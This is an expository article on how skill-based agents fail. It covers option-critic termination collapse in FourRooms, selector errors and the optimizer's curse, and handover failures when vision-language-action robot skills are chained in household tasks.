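# How agents fail when choosing and switching between learned skills

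## How an agent chooses between skills, and what can go wrong

In robotics and artificial intelligence, a skill is a reusable behavior that an agent can call as a unit, such as a routine for opening doors, a web search, or a language model trained for one kind of question. An agent with several skills also needs a selector, a component that decides which skill runs when. The selector may be a fixed rule, a learned policy or a language model, and researchers call its work arbitration. Separating the selector from the skills is an old idea. Bryson's *Hierarchy and Sequence vs. Full Parallelism in Action Selection* describes a control architecture in which each behavior does its own sensing and acting, while a separate mechanism with priorities and triggers determines when it runs. This separation lets engineers build and test skills one at a time, and the selector chooses among a dozen skills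 instead of thousands of motor commands. However, an agent whose skills all work can still fail if the selector calls the wrong skill or calls the right one at the wrong time.

A kitchen robot might have three skills: navigate, grasp and place. To move a mug from the table to a shelf, its selector has to call navigate, grasp, navigate again and then place. At each call, it has to choose which skill to run, when to stop it and what to run next.

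### The parts of a skill

The usual formal answer comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from numerical rewards which actions to take in which states. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, defined a skill of this kind, which they named an option, as a triple ⟨I, π, β⟩:

- I, the initiation set, contains the states in which the option may start.
- π, the policy, gives the probability of each action in each state while the option runs.
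- β, the termination condition, gives for each state the probability that the option stops on arriving there.

The selector picks an option whose initiation set contains the current state, using a "policy over options" μ that assigns a probability to each available option in each state. The option's policy π then picks an action, the world moves to a new state s′, and the option stops with probability β(s′). If it does not stop, π picks another action. Once it stops, the selector chooses again.

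For the robot's grasp, the initiation set I might contain the states in which the mug is in view and within reach of the arm. The policy moves the arm and closes the fingers, and the termination probability β equals 1 when the fingers hold the mug or when the mug has dropped out of view. Sutton and colleagues give a similar example of a robot docking with its charger, and point out that nobody has to specify what the docking policy does in rooms where the charger is out of sight. They also note that an option cannot time out if β depends only on the current state, because the option's running time cannot be determined from the state alone. A rule such as "give up after thirty seconds" needs a termination condition that depends on everything that has happened since the option began.

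A skill's formal initiation set contains the states where the skill is allowed to start, which can include states where it is likely to fail. Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025) observe in *Discovering Temporal Structure*, a survey of hierarchical reinforcement learning, that researchers often let every skill start anywhere. For a working robot, it is more useful to know the states from which the skill has a reasonable chance of success. If the skill does not include that information, the selector has to supply it.

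### Other systems with the same three questions

In behavior trees, which game developers invented and roboticists adopted, the layout of the branches determines how an agent switches between skills. Pereira and Engel (2015), in *A Framework for Constrained and Adaptive Behavior-Based Agents*, describe a controller that repeatedly runs through the branches in order of priority, with each branch returning success, failure or "still running". Priority determines which skill runs, and the returned status determines when it ends. The next branch in line is the fallback, the behavior that takes over when the preferred one has failed or cannot run. Pereira and Engel add learning to such trees and prove a formal connection with options.

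Skills for agents built on language models need one more part, an interface, because a language model or another program has to invoke them explicitly. In *SoK*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) define a skill by an applicability condition, a policy and a termination condition, which correspond to I, π and β, plus a callable interface with a name, parameters and a return type. They argue that without the termination condition, callers do not know when to resume. They use "tool" for something simpler than a skill, a single call with no decisions inside it. The call ends when it returns, so the agent must decide whether to accept the result, call again or give up. An orchestrator, a language model that plans a task and hands out its steps, may hold the start and stop conditions for all the skills below it. In *Skill-Pro* (2026), these conditions are plain-language sentences that the selector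 reads, so a careless description can produce a wrong choice even when the skill's procedure is sound.

A model router is the simplest case. *The Capability Frontier* (2026) defines it as a function from a prompt to one of several language models. The chosen model runs until it finishes its answer, and the process ends there unless the system allows a second call. Chen (2026) stresses in *What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?* that the router chooses before the answer exists, so it has no partial result to react to. The kitchen robot, by contrast, can see that it is driving toward the wrong table.

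### How the choice fails

The simplest failure is choosing the wrong skill, as when the robot calls place with an empty gripper. This can happen even when every skill works well. In *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning*, Simpkins and Isbell (2019) simulated a rabbit on a grid with one module for finding food and another for avoiding a wolf. A standard method adds the modules' value estimates and takes the action with the highest total. They then multiplied the wolf module's rewards by ten, as might happen if a different programmer had written it. This scaling doesn't change which action the module rates highest, but its estimates now outweighed the food module's, and the agent settled at a lower score. The score did not drop when an arbitrator learned which module to follow from a reward of its own. However, Simpkins and Isbell cite earlier work showing that with three or more actions,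 no method of combining the modules' preferences can satisfy five reasonable conditions at once, a version of Arrow's impossibility theorem about voting.

An agent can choose the right skill but stop it too late or too early. Under the most common scheme, which Klissarov and colleagues call call-and-return, the selector waits until the running option terminates, so a robot driving to the table keeps going even if someone takes the mug away. Alternatively, the agent can interrupt option o in state s whenever Q(s, o) < V(s), where Q(s, o) is the value of continuing the option and V(s) is the value of choosing afresh. If the options stay fixed and the values are accurate, this does at least as well as waiting. But an agent that is still learning its options may learn to stop each one after a single step, and then it no longer has skills in any useful sense. Learned termination has to overcome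 this problem. A skill can also stop before it has done its job, as when a grasp ends once the fingers touch the mug but before they hold it.

An agent can also fail at the handover, when one skill stops and the next must start from the state left behind. Suppose navigate counts as finished anywhere within a meter of the table, and the arm reaches seventy centimeters. If navigate ends ninety centimeters away, it has finished correctly by its own rule, but grasp cannot start. Sutton and colleagues' definition of the sequence "a, then b" covers this case by omitting b if a ends outside b's initiation set, but the agent still fails to pick up the mug.

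Endless switching occurs when each of two skills leaves the world in a state that triggers the other. For example, a robot that is too far from a mug to grasp it drives closer. From there the edge of the counter hides the mug, so the robot backs up to look, and is then too far away again. Endless repetition has the same cause, which is that a deterministic selector without memory always makes the same choice in the same state. In the architecture that Bryson describes, the selector retries a failed element unless some form of memory or habituation blocks it.

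Finally, the fallback may be missing or wrong. With no fallback, a robot that has failed to grasp an object stands in front of the table indefinitely. A wrong fallback can make things worse. For example, opening the gripper after a fault is harmless if the hand is empty, but it drops a mug held at shoulder height. In a forklift example in *Progress Constraints for Reinforcement Learning in Behavior Trees* (2026), an unmet safety condition makes the whole tree return failure and triggers an emergency stop, which is a sensible fallback wherever standing still is safe.

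### Whose fault it was

These failures need different repairs. If no available skill would have worked in that state, the failure is a coverage gap, and the agent needs a new skill. This happens when a mug is in a closed drawer and the robot cannot open drawers. If an available skill would have worked but the selector chose one that would not, the failure is a selection error, and the agent needs a better selector. If the selector chose a suitable skill in a state where it could start, but the skill still failed, the failure is an execution error, and the agent needs more practice with that skill.

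The boundaries between types of failure depend on what each skill is expected to do. Klissarov and colleagues mention a door-opening skill that fails on a stuck door, which needs an unusual push and jiggle. This is an execution error if the skill is supposed to open stuck doors, and a coverage gap if it isn't.

An unready handover is even harder to classify. When grasp cannot reach the mug, it has not failed in execution, because it never had a state it could start from. If the robot has a skill for shuffling twenty centimeters forward, the selector should have called it, and the fault is a selection error. If it has no such skill, the failure looks like a coverage gap, yet a slightly different stopping point for navigate would have prevented it. Navigate could be blamed, but only if its task was to leave the robot within arm's reach, and its termination condition was set at a meter. The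 classification depends on what state navigate should leave for grasp, which often nobody has written down.

Chance also complicates the phrase "would have worked". Chen distinguishes two benchmarks for judging a router. One is the best success rate possible from committing to a single model in advance; the other gives credit whenever any model's recorded answer is right. With ten models that each answer a question correctly 10% of the time, independently of one another, the first figure is 10% and the second is 65%. Scoring the router against the second would therefore count as "selection error" 55 percentage points that no router could have avoided. In Chen's data from eleven open models, under the same assumption of independence, the gap was only 0.4 percentage points on a set of school mathematics problems, 3.5 on harder mathematics and 5.1 on graduate-level science questions. Even so,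 it is fairer to judge a choice by the chances beforehand, so a robot that picks a grasp with a 60% success rate over one with 50% has not chosen badly if it drops the mug.

### Ten steps in a row

Small error rates add up over a long task. Suppose a job takes ten steps, the selector picks the right skill 98% of the time, the right skill then works 95% of the time, and a wrong choice always spoils the job. If all these events are independent, each step succeeds with probability 0.98 × 0.95 = 0.931.

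| Agent | Calculation | Chance of finishing all ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| As described | 0.931¹⁰ | 49% |
| Perfect choice, same skills | 0.95¹⁰ | 60% |
| Same choice, perfect skills | 0.98¹⁰ | 82% |

About 51 out of a hundred jobs fail. A perfect selector would prevent 11 of these failures, and perfect skills would prevent 33. The other 7 jobs contain both kinds of error, so fixing only one kind wouldn't be enough. Replacing one component with a perfect version is called oracle substitution, and here it shows that the engineer should work on the skills first.

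A job's success rate depends heavily on whether its steps fail independently. Chen shows that the separate success rates of several models do not determine the chance that at least one succeeds, and the same reasoning applies to the chance that at least one step fails. If we know only that each of ten steps fails 6.9% of the time, the chance that at least one fails can be anywhere from 6.9% to 69%, so the job succeeds between 31% and 93% of the time. It succeeds 93% of the time if all the failures fall in the same runs, perhaps on days when the robot's camera is dirty, and 31% of the time if each failure spoils a different run.

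In real agents, skill failures are not independent, so the completion rate can be higher or lower than 49%. Shared causes such as poor lighting or a misread instruction raise it by concentrating the failures in fewer runs. Handovers tend to lower it, because engineers usually test a skill from a tidy starting state, whereas in a real run it starts from whatever state the previous skill left. For example, grasping a mug by the rim counts as a success but makes the next placement harder. Retries also help less than they would if attempts were independent. Two independent attempts, each with a 95% chance of success, would both fail only one time in 400, but a robot's attempts are not independent when it repeats the same grasp on the same badly lit mug.

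### Picking the highest of several noisy estimates

Many selectors estimate how well each skill would do and choose the skill with the highest estimate. Even when each estimate is right on average, the highest one tends to be too high, because a skill can come out on top either because it is good or because its trials happened to go well. Smith and Winkler (2006) named and analyzed this effect in business decisions in *The Optimizer's Curse*.

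In symbols, let vᵢ be the true value of skill i and eᵢ its estimate, correct on average. The selector picks the skill j with the highest estimate, while b is the skill that is truly best. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a proof in one line:

eⱼ − vⱼ ≥ eⱼ − v_b ≥ e_b − v_b

The first step holds because no true value exceeds v_b, and the second holds because no estimate exceeds eⱼ. The right-hand side averages zero, so the left-hand side, which is the overestimate of the chosen skill's value, averages at least zero.

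The size of the overestimate depends on the number of skills. If all the skills have the same true value and each estimate has independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of one, the highest estimate exceeds the true value by an average of 0.56 for two skills, 0.85 for three and 1.42 for eight. Choosing among these skills does no harm because they are equally good, but the overestimate does harm when the selector compares the highest estimate with an option whose value it knows accurately. Suppose eight skills are each worth 0 and the agent can instead ask a person for help, which has a known value of 1. The highest of the eight estimates exceeds 1 about three times in four, and each time the selector chooses a skill when asking for help would be better. With two skills, this happens 29% of the time. Adding skills therefore makes the agent less likely to ask for help,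 even though the new skills are no better than the old ones.

When the true values differ, noise can also make the selector choose the wrong skill. For three skills spaced one unit apart, it chooses the best one only 73% of the time. The expected overestimate is 0.54. The original paper printed 0.22, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected after tracing it to a mistake in their simulation. Wider spacing reduces the effect, as do errors shared across the estimates, because an error that raises every estimate equally doesn't change their ranking. Unequal testing can also lead to wrong choices. If a well-tested grasp has a known value of 0, and a new grasp has a true value half a unit lower and an estimate with one unit of noise, the selector will choose the new, worse grasp 31% of the time.

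Smith and Winkler recommend treating the estimates skeptically by combining each with a prior expectation, so that a skill with few trials must have a better record to be chosen. Ben-Haim points out the difficulty of deciding where the prior should come from. For a robot, past results with similar skills seem a reasonable starting point, though they will be least informative for novel skills, where the prior matters most.

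The problem is worse in systems that revise themselves and keep whatever tests well. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) considers a change that makes the system worse by an amount e, measured with normally distributed noise of standard deviation e. A rule that accepts any change with a positive measured effect will accept this one about 16% of the time. When it does, the measurement overstates the true effect by 1.53e on average, so the system records a gain of about half of e for a change that made it worse by e.

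## Option-critic in FourRooms: learned rules for stopping a skill

An agent uses value estimates to decide which skill to start and when to stop it, so errors in those estimates can make it stop at the wrong time. *The Option-Critic Architecture* (Bacon, Harb and Precup, 2016) introduced option-critic, a method that learns the skills, their stopping rules and the rule for choosing among them together from the task's reward. Most earlier methods first looked for useful subgoals, such as doorways, then trained a skill to reach each one. With option-critic, the designer only has to choose the number of skills.

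The paper's simplest test of option-critic used FourRooms, a small grid world of four rooms joined by doorways. The goal was in the east doorway for 1,000 episodes, then moved to a random cell in the lower right room. Across 350 runs, the option-critic agents recovered from this change faster than two kinds of agent without options. They also learned to stop their options most often near doorways, although nobody had specified that doorways were useful.

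These results seemed to show that an agent can learn when to stop a skill and benefit from doing so. In *When Do Options Help?*, Liu and Jing (2026) tested options in FourRooms again with tighter controls and reached a different conclusion. In their experiments, performance improved with the number of options even when every option stopped after a single step.

### What option-critic learns

An option-critic agent has a policy and a termination function for each option, a selector, and a "critic" that estimates values. Every option may start in every state. Each step of learning goes as follows:

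1. The running option o picks an action, and the agent observes the reward and the new state s′.
2. The critic updates its estimate of the reward that follows from taking that action under that option.
3. The option's policy shifts toward actions with high estimated values.
4. The termination function shifts according to whether continuing looks better or worse than choosing again.
5. The option stops with probability β(s′). If it stops, the selector usually picks the option with the highest estimated value and occasionally picks one at random.

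The fourth step follows from the value of arriving in s′ while option o is running:

U(o, s′) = (1 − β(s′)) · Q(s′, o) + β(s′) · V(s′)

Q is the value of continuing and V is the value of choosing again. Raising β(s′) moves weight from Q to V, so it increases U if V is larger and decreases U if Q is larger. The learning rule therefore depends on the option advantage, A(s′, o) = Q(s′, o) − V(s′). It makes stopping more likely when the advantage is negative and less likely when it is positive.

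However, if the selector always takes the best option, V is the value of that option, so the advantage can never be positive. Suppose two options are worth 10 and 8 in some state. While the better one is running, its advantage is 0 and its termination function does not change. While the other is running, its advantage is −2 and stopping becomes more likely. The update never pushes toward continuing in any state.

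This depends on how V is defined. *Temporally Extended Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) describes V as the expected value of switching to a newly selected option, which allows for a selector that sometimes picks a worse option. If the selector picks the better option 95% of the time, V is 9.9 and the better option has an advantage of +0.1, so it comes to run slightly longer. In the version that Liu and Jing studied, V is the maximum over the option values.

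### Options that last one step and options that never end

Bacon and colleagues noticed that their options tended to get shorter during training. They explained that an agent can in theory solve any such task with single actions, so the reward alone gives it no reason to keep options long. *When Waiting is not an Option* (Harb, Bacon and colleagues, 2017) reports the same problem in Atari video games. Without a correction, the stopping probability quickly rose to 100%, and each option lasted a single step.

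Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019) point out in *The Termination Critic* that noise in the value estimates contributes to this collapse. An option should stop when another is better, but during learning another often looks better by chance. If eight options are equally good and their estimates have independent noise, the running option has the highest estimate only one time in eight. The other seven times, the update makes it more likely to stop.

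Options can also fail in the opposite way, by never ending. Johnson and Weitzenfeld (2025), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Goal Spatial Navigation with Autonomous Mobile Robots*, produced both failures with a simulated robot in a four-room maze. Like Bacon and colleagues, who wanted to keep their options from shrinking, they added a margin to the option advantage, but they also varied its size. The average option lasted 1.03 steps with no margin and 45 steps with a margin of 0.08, nearly the whole of the robot's 50-step path to the goal.

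The selector has to choose an option at every move if options last one step, and it has no further choices to make if an option never ends. The long options were much worse in this maze. The robot with one-step options settled on a 31-step path after about 92,000 steps of training, whereas the robot with a margin of 0.08 had not settled on a path when training ended at 500,000 steps.

### Interrupting a skill when the values are estimates

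Interrupting an option when Q(s, o) < V(s) never lowers the agent's expected return if the values are exact and the selector's policy is fixed. Sutton and colleagues proved that it raises the expected return from every state that can lead to such an interruption. In their example, an agent crosses an open space using seven options, each of which goes straight to one landmark. The agent needs 600 steps if it must reach each landmark before choosing again, and 474 if it can switch earlier and cut corners. The shortest path takes 425.

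A learning agent does not meet this theorem's conditions, because its values are estimates from limited experience and its selector changes as those estimates change. Option-critic's termination update moves toward a rule that continues an option only if Q(s, o) is greater than V(s). Liu and Jing analyzed this rule and found that its effect depends on whether the selector and the stopping rule use the same values.

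If they do, and V is the highest of the options' values, no option can be worth more than V. The rule therefore stops every option at every step. If the running option is still the best, the selector picks it again. The agent behaves as it would with no stopping rule, so learning the rule achieves nothing. This is consistent with the landmark example, where the improvement also came from reconsidering often. Sutton and colleagues noted that an agent could choose again at every step and still benefit from its options, because they can help it find good values faster.

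The stopping rule can do harm when it uses different values from the selector. Many selectors encourage exploration by adding a bonus to the estimated values of rarely tried options. If the stopping rule leaves out this bonus, it can keep the current option running when the selector would have switched to another. The agent then never collects the experience that would correct a mistaken estimate.

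Liu and Jing prove this with an example that has one state and two options, each with two actions. Each action of the good option gives a reward of 1 with probability 3/4 and 0 otherwise, while each action of the bad option always gives 1/2. The agent starts by trying each action once, first the good option's and then the bad option's. With probability 1/16, both of the good option's actions give 0, so the agent estimates the good option's value as 0 and the bad option's as 1/2.

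The agent then continues with the bad option, whose bonus shrinks with more trials. By step seven, under the standard bonus formula, the good option scores 1.97 and the bad option 1.89, so the selector would try the good option. But the stopping rule compares the estimates without bonuses, 0 for the good option and 1/2 for the bad one, and continues with the bad option. These estimates never change, so the agent keeps the bad option forever and loses an average of 1/4 per step.

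The usual measure of such losses is regret, the total reward an agent gives up compared with always making the best choice. With this stopping rule, the expected regret after T steps is at least (T − 2)/64, even though that average includes runs that start well. For an agent that stops at every step, it is at most 64 ln T + 2.2. After a million steps, the expected regret is at least 15,600 with the stopping rule and at most 890 for the agent that stops at every step. Choosing a new option at the start of each episode does not always help, because the task may force the agent to begin with the bad option each time.

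This is a worst case, and Liu and Jing also give an example in which the stopping rule helps. If the agent is already running the best option, blocking exploration keeps it from wasting steps on a worse one. The proof assumes a selector that explores by adding bonuses, whereas option-critic's selector in FourRooms picks a random option 10% of the time. The proof rules out a general guarantee for learned stopping, but experiments are needed to measure how much the problem matters in practice.

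### Learned stopping compared with always stopping

Liu and Jing's version of FourRooms has 104 free cells, one of which is the goal, leaving 103 non-goal states. They trained agents with one, two, four or eight options for 1,000 episodes of at most 1,000 steps each. They repeated this under five settings for random movement, from none to frequent slips or jumps. Each condition used the same 350 random seeds, so they could compare matched pairs of agents.

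The experiments also used two kinds of reward. The original experiment used a sparse reward, which gives the agent 1 for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise. The other is a constant penalty of 1 per step, so the best policy takes the shortest path to the goal. The same agent can do much worse under one reward than under the other, so the two sets of results are not interchangeable.

One experiment measured the value of learned stopping by comparing ordinary option-critic with a version that always stops after one step. Under the sparse reward, the effect reversed as the number of options grew. With two options, learned stopping cut the number of steps to the goal by 12% to 24%, depending on the movement setting. With four, the difference was 5% or less in either direction. With eight, learned stopping increased the number of steps by 11% to 37%. This fits the theory, because a selector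 with more options has more to explore and so loses more when the stopping rule blocks exploration. Versions with neural networks showed no consistent pattern.

These figures come from the last 100 episodes of training, when the agents were still exploring, so a bad result could reflect either what an agent had learned or how randomly it was acting. For their other tests, Liu and Jing froze the agents after training and switched off random actions inside the options. They then calculated the exact expected number of steps, averaged over all 103 starting states, with the selector still choosing at random 10% of the time.

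Under the constant penalty, there was no clear difference between the two versions in this frozen test at any number of options. The expected number of steps fell from 962 with one option to 117 with eight when stopping was learned, and from 963 to 122 when it was forced. The reversal under the sparse reward may therefore reflect how the agents behave during training more than what they finally learn, although the two comparisons also use different rewards. In both comparisons, extra options helped even when no option lasted longer than a step.

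In Johnson and Weitzenfeld's simulated maze, a robot with learned stopping settled on a path after about 118,000 steps of training, compared with 173,000 when every option stopped after one step. The final paths were equally long. The learned stopping rule included a margin of 0.01, so it was not trained on reward alone. What appears to be the same four-option agent averaged from 113,000 to 175,000 training steps across four experiments, a range as wide as the difference they attribute to learned stopping.

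### Separating unusable skills from bad choices

If longer skills don't explain the improvement, something else about having more options must, so Liu and Jing checked every option in every state. Under the constant cost, an action is acceptable if it moves the agent along a shortest path to the goal, and 65 of the 103 states have two such actions. An option is workable in a state if its preferred action there is acceptable.

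A state is a coverage gap if no option is workable there, and a selection error if some option is workable but the selector's top choice is not. The figures below are for option-critic with learned stopping, under the constant cost and in the setting with the most frequent random jumps.

| Number of options | No option workable | Workable option passed over | Workable option chosen | Expected steps to goal |
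|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.0% | 0% | 41.0% | 960 |
| 2 | 36.5% | 17.6% | 45.9% | 876 |
| 4 | 15.5% | 32.9% | 51.6% | 509 |
| 8 | 3.9% | 42.7% | 53.4% | 221 |

With eight options, the average option was still unworkable in 59.4% of states, almost the same as when there was only one. But the options failed in different places, so all eight failed together in only 3.9% of states. If their failures had been independent, this would have been 1.5%. About six independent options would give the observed 3.9%.

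The selector failed to use most of the new coverage. The share of states with no workable option fell by 55 percentage points, but the share where the selector chose a workable option rose by only 12. A perfect selector would have made no difference with one option, but with eight it would have made an acceptable choice in 96% of states instead of 53%. As the number of options grew, the main source of failure therefore shifted from the options to the selector.

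The agent became more than four times faster even though its choices improved very little. One likely reason is that the selector still picks a random option 10% of the time, which can get the agent moving again in a state where the selector prefers the wrong option. If every option in a state is wrong, a random pick doesn't help, and the agent has to wait for a slip or jump to move it somewhere else.

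This test has no separate category for execution errors, so an option that prefers the wrong move in a state counts as unworkable there, even if it is only poorly trained. The coverage gaps in the table are therefore places where existing skills need better training, not where a new skill is needed. The test also scores each move separately, so an option that takes a detour counts as unworkable along the detour, even if it eventually reaches the goal.

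### How one option can be enough

The options learned badly because they stopped exploring almost immediately. Each option in the original FourRooms program turns its preferences into probabilities using a very low "temperature", a setting that makes small differences in preference decisive. Together, the temperature and the learning rate multiply each apparent advantage of an action by 250. If an option starts with four equally likely moves and the first one it tries looks better than average by 0.008, that move's probability rises from 25% to 71%. If the move looks better by 0.032, its probability rises to about 99.9%.

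After that, the option almost never takes the other three moves in that state, so it cannot learn that one of them is better. The critic's value estimates are unreliable early in training, so the move that the option settles on is close to arbitrary. Liu and Jing call this policy necrosis.

To test whether a lack of exploration was the cause, they trained agents under the sparse reward for 500 episodes and made two copies of each. For the remaining 500 episodes, one copy continued as before while the other took a random action 10% of the time. They tested both copies without these random actions, so any difference had to come from what the agents had learned.

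With one option, the copy that explored took 55.4 steps on average to reach the goal, and the other copy took 306.7. The exploring copy did better with all 350 seeds. Its random actions gave the option new experience in states where it had settled on a bad move, so its policy could change.

The table shows the expected number of steps for each number of options, averaged over the five movement settings. Under the sparse reward, exploration began halfway through training. The constant-cost figures come from a separate comparison, in which all the agents stopped their options at every step.

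| Number of options | Sparse reward, no exploration within options | Sparse reward, exploration | Constant cost, no exploration within options | Constant cost, exploration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 306.7 | 55.4 | 963.2 | 36.5 |
| 2 | 152.9 | 67.2 | 822.3 | 45.2 |
| 4 | 79.1 | 69.3 | 384.4 | 55.1 |
| 8 | 56.4 | 60.4 | 122.5 | 85.0 |

Under the sparse reward, one option with exploration did about as well as eight without it. An agent with one option has no skills to choose between, so FourRooms does not require a selector. Extra options had helped by compensating for a fault in how each option learned. Once exploration fixed that fault, extra options mostly made performance worse, because the agent had to divide the same amount of experience among more options and the selector had more options to tell apart.

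These results show that a hierarchy can appear to speed up learning by hiding a fault at a lower level. A researcher who looked only at the columns without exploration could easily conclude that the agent benefits from having many skills. Klissarov and colleagues warn of another risk, that a hierarchy poorly matched to the problem can slow learning.

### Ways to keep options from collapsing

The most direct remedy is to penalize the agent for switching. Harb and colleagues call this penalty a deliberation cost, because choosing a new option takes more computation than continuing with the current one. A penalty of η adds η to the option advantage in the termination update. The update then makes an option last longer if its value is less than η below the value of choosing again, and end sooner if it is further below. In the maze game Amidar, agents trained with this penalty kept the same option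 for long stretches and switched mainly at intersections.

Choosing η is difficult. In the simpler form of the method, which ignores the cost of future switches, the score in the game Hero rose from 2,625 without a cost to 20,100 with a cost of 0.02, then fell to 13,490 with a cost of 0.03. A cost that matters in a game with small rewards may have almost no effect in a game with large ones. If the cost is larger than the differences between the options' values, there is no benefit to stopping any option. Harutyunyan and colleagues found that even with a deliberation cost, options in FourRooms tended to either always stop or never stop.

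*Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic* (2026) replaces the fixed switching penalty with a learned one that depends on the state and the current option. The penalty can then be low at an intersection and high in the middle of a corridor. Nobody has to choose a single value for the whole task, but the agent has to estimate one more quantity.

Harutyunyan and colleagues instead trained the stopping rule without the reward. Their method, the Termination Critic, trains each option to end in a predictable place, while the options' policies still learn from the reward. It measures predictability by the entropy of the states where an option ends, which is zero if the option always ends in the same state and grows as the endings spread out. An option that ends equally often in four doorways has an entropy of two bits. Predictable endings should also make it easier to switch skills, since the next one would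 usually start from a familiar state.

In a version of FourRooms where the goal moved every 20 episodes, agents with the Termination Critic learned faster than agents with a deliberation cost, and their options mostly stopped in small, distinct regions. However, the entropy of an option's end states is equally low for any single end state, whether or not that state is useful for the task. In a small example, the method tended to choose the state that the option visited most often.

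In *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments* (2026), Henaff, Fujimoto and colleagues removed the learned stopping rule. Their selector chooses an option and the number of steps to run it, which must be a power of two. They argue that running a good option once for sixteen steps earns about the same reward as running it twice for eight steps each, so a term in the training objective that encourages varied choices should keep the selector from always picking the shortest length. They did not observe a collapse to single steps.

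They trained agents this way on 30 billion frames of the computer game NetHack, and these agents clearly outperformed ones without options. In most of their experiments, though, each option had its own reward function from the start, which option-critic does not need. An agent that has committed to sixteen steps also cannot stop after three if the situation changes. The selector can learn to choose short runs in uncertain situations, but it has to recognize those situations beforehand.

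Liu and Jing describe the deliberation cost and the Termination Critic as stopgaps because both restrain constant stopping without removing its cause. This seems fair for the deliberation cost, which only adds an opposing incentive. It fits the Termination Critic less well, since that method doesn't use reward to decide when to stop. Liu and Jing acknowledge that their proof covers only stopping rules trained on reward, and leave open whether either method can be shown to help.

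### Limits of the FourRooms test

Liu and Jing trained each agent on one goal that never moved, so their experiments do not test whether skills can be reused in new tasks, which is a major reason for learning them. The original FourRooms experiment did move the goal, but it compared agents with options to agents without them. It did not include agents whose options always stopped after one step, so it cannot show whether learned stopping helped agents recover after the goal moved.

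Separating the faults also requires knowing every acceptable action in every state. A computer can work these out exactly for FourRooms, which has 103 states and known rules of movement. Nobody has such a list for a robot in a kitchen, so researchers would need a substitute, such as the actions of a well-trained reference policy. Mistakes in that substitute could make a good choice look like a selection error or hide a real error.

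## Household robots: handing over from one skill to the next

In FourRooms, every option could start in every state, so the agent never had to prepare for its next skill. A household robot has to prepare because, for example, it can grasp a mug only if its navigation skill stopped close enough to it. Two consecutive skills therefore need a contract that specifies which states the first may end in and the second must be able to start from. A handover can fail because of the selector, one of the skills, or a contract that is missing or wrong.

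### Skill chaining and two classic repairs

In 2009, George Konidaris and Andrew Barto introduced skill chaining, a method that trains each skill to end where the next can begin. The agent works backward from the goal. It first learns a skill that reaches the goal, along with the states from which that skill succeeds, called its initiation set. It then trains a second skill to reach those states, a third to reach the second's initiation set, and so on.

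Engineers usually train each robot skill separately, often from human demonstrations, and put the skills in order afterward. One skill may then end in a state that the next wasn't trained to start from. A classic repair is to widen the next skill's training to include the states in which the previous skill ends. In *BOSS*, a benchmark for chained robot skills, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) point out that the range of states to cover can grow considerably, and that frequent mismatches mean frequent retraining.

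The other repair retrains the previous skill to finish in a narrower range of states that resemble the next skill's usual starts. According to *Demonstration-Free Skill Composition for Navigation and Manipulation* (Nouri, Mohammadi and Cruz, 2026), the main methods of this kind need expert demonstrations to define those starts. Narrowing also suits the skill to only one successor. A navigation skill that always stops where the robot can grasp a mug may leave it badly placed to open a refrigerator.

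Many current robot skills are vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. *Long-VLA* (2025) notes that repairs that adjust a skill by trial and error using a reward are also harder to apply to these models, because they usually learn from recorded demonstrations that contain no reward.

### The same skills alone and in sequence

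*Diagnosing Semantic Handoff Failures in Agent-Orchestrated Vision-Language-Action Skill Composition* (Rui, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when engineers chain such skills without either repair. The experiments used BEHAVIOR-1K, a simulated benchmark of household activities. Each of six groups of skills, such as grasping and opening doors, had its own checkpoint (a saved set of trained weights) of π0.5, a widely used vision-language-action model.

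A planning agent ran these skills through typed calls. Each call named a skill and the objects involved, and also contained the instruction for the policy, a maximum number of steps, the interval between checks and a condition that should hold when the skill ends. Each call proceeded as follows:

1. The policy ran for 200 simulator steps.
2. A verifier, in this case a general vision-language model, looked at images from the head and both wrists and judged whether the condition held.
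3. If the verifier answered yes with a confidence above 0.6, the agent moved on to the next skill.
4. Otherwise the policy continued until it had used up its steps, usually 800, or the agent changed the plan.

The verifier served as the termination condition β because the policies could not reliably signal that they had finished. Since it checked only at intervals, a robot that grasped a mug just after one check would keep running its grasping policy for almost 200 more steps, until the next check.

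Rui and colleagues first tested each skill separately, starting from snapshots, which are simulator states saved when a human demonstrator began that skill. The verifier checked whether the skill succeeded, and people reviewed its results.

| Skill | Successes from snapshots | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Move to an object | 27 of 35 | 77% |
| Pick up | 28 of 29 | 97% |
| Place in a container | 11 of 13 | 85% |
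| Place on a surface | 6 of 6 | 100% |
| Open a door | 7 of 7 | 100% |
| Close a door | 4 of 6 | 67% |
| Turn on a switch | 7 of 8 | 88% |

They did not test pressing a button alone, and they give no separate score for placing one object next to another.

They then ran the same checkpoints in sequence on ten household tasks, three times each. Each skill now started from whatever state the previous one had left. The robot completed an average of 19.5% of the steps in each task's reference plan. It completed half of the four-step plan for turning on a radio and 46% of the eight-step plan for making microwave popcorn, but only 6% of the 26-step plan for freezing pies. It completed no steps of the Easter egg hiding task in any run.

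Some of this drop would occur even with perfect handovers, because errors accumulate over a long plan. Across all the snapshot tests, the skills succeeded in 90 of 104 attempts, or 87%. If each step succeeded at that rate independently and a run ended at its first failure, the robot would complete about 45% of the average plan. It actually completed less than half that share, even though the agent could retry failed steps. If the snapshot scores are taken at face value, something about running in a sequence made the skills much worse.

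### Where the chained runs failed

For one round of ten runs, Rui and colleagues sorted 130 failed skill attempts by cause, using the verifier's written reasons:

- In 58 attempts, the robot reached the right place but fumbled the action. Failed grasps accounted for 31 of these, switches, buttons and handles that did not move for 15, and misplaced objects for 12.
- In 37, the target was out of view or the robot went for the wrong object.
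- In 35, navigation stopped too far away for the next skill to start.

Rui and colleagues attribute all three groups of failures to the skills. This is reasonable for the fumbled actions, although an awkward starting position may have caused some of them. It is less convincing for the second group, because some of the task scripts used names such as "door" without specifying which door. If the selector's call specifies only "the door" in a room with two, the call may be why the robot goes to the wrong one.

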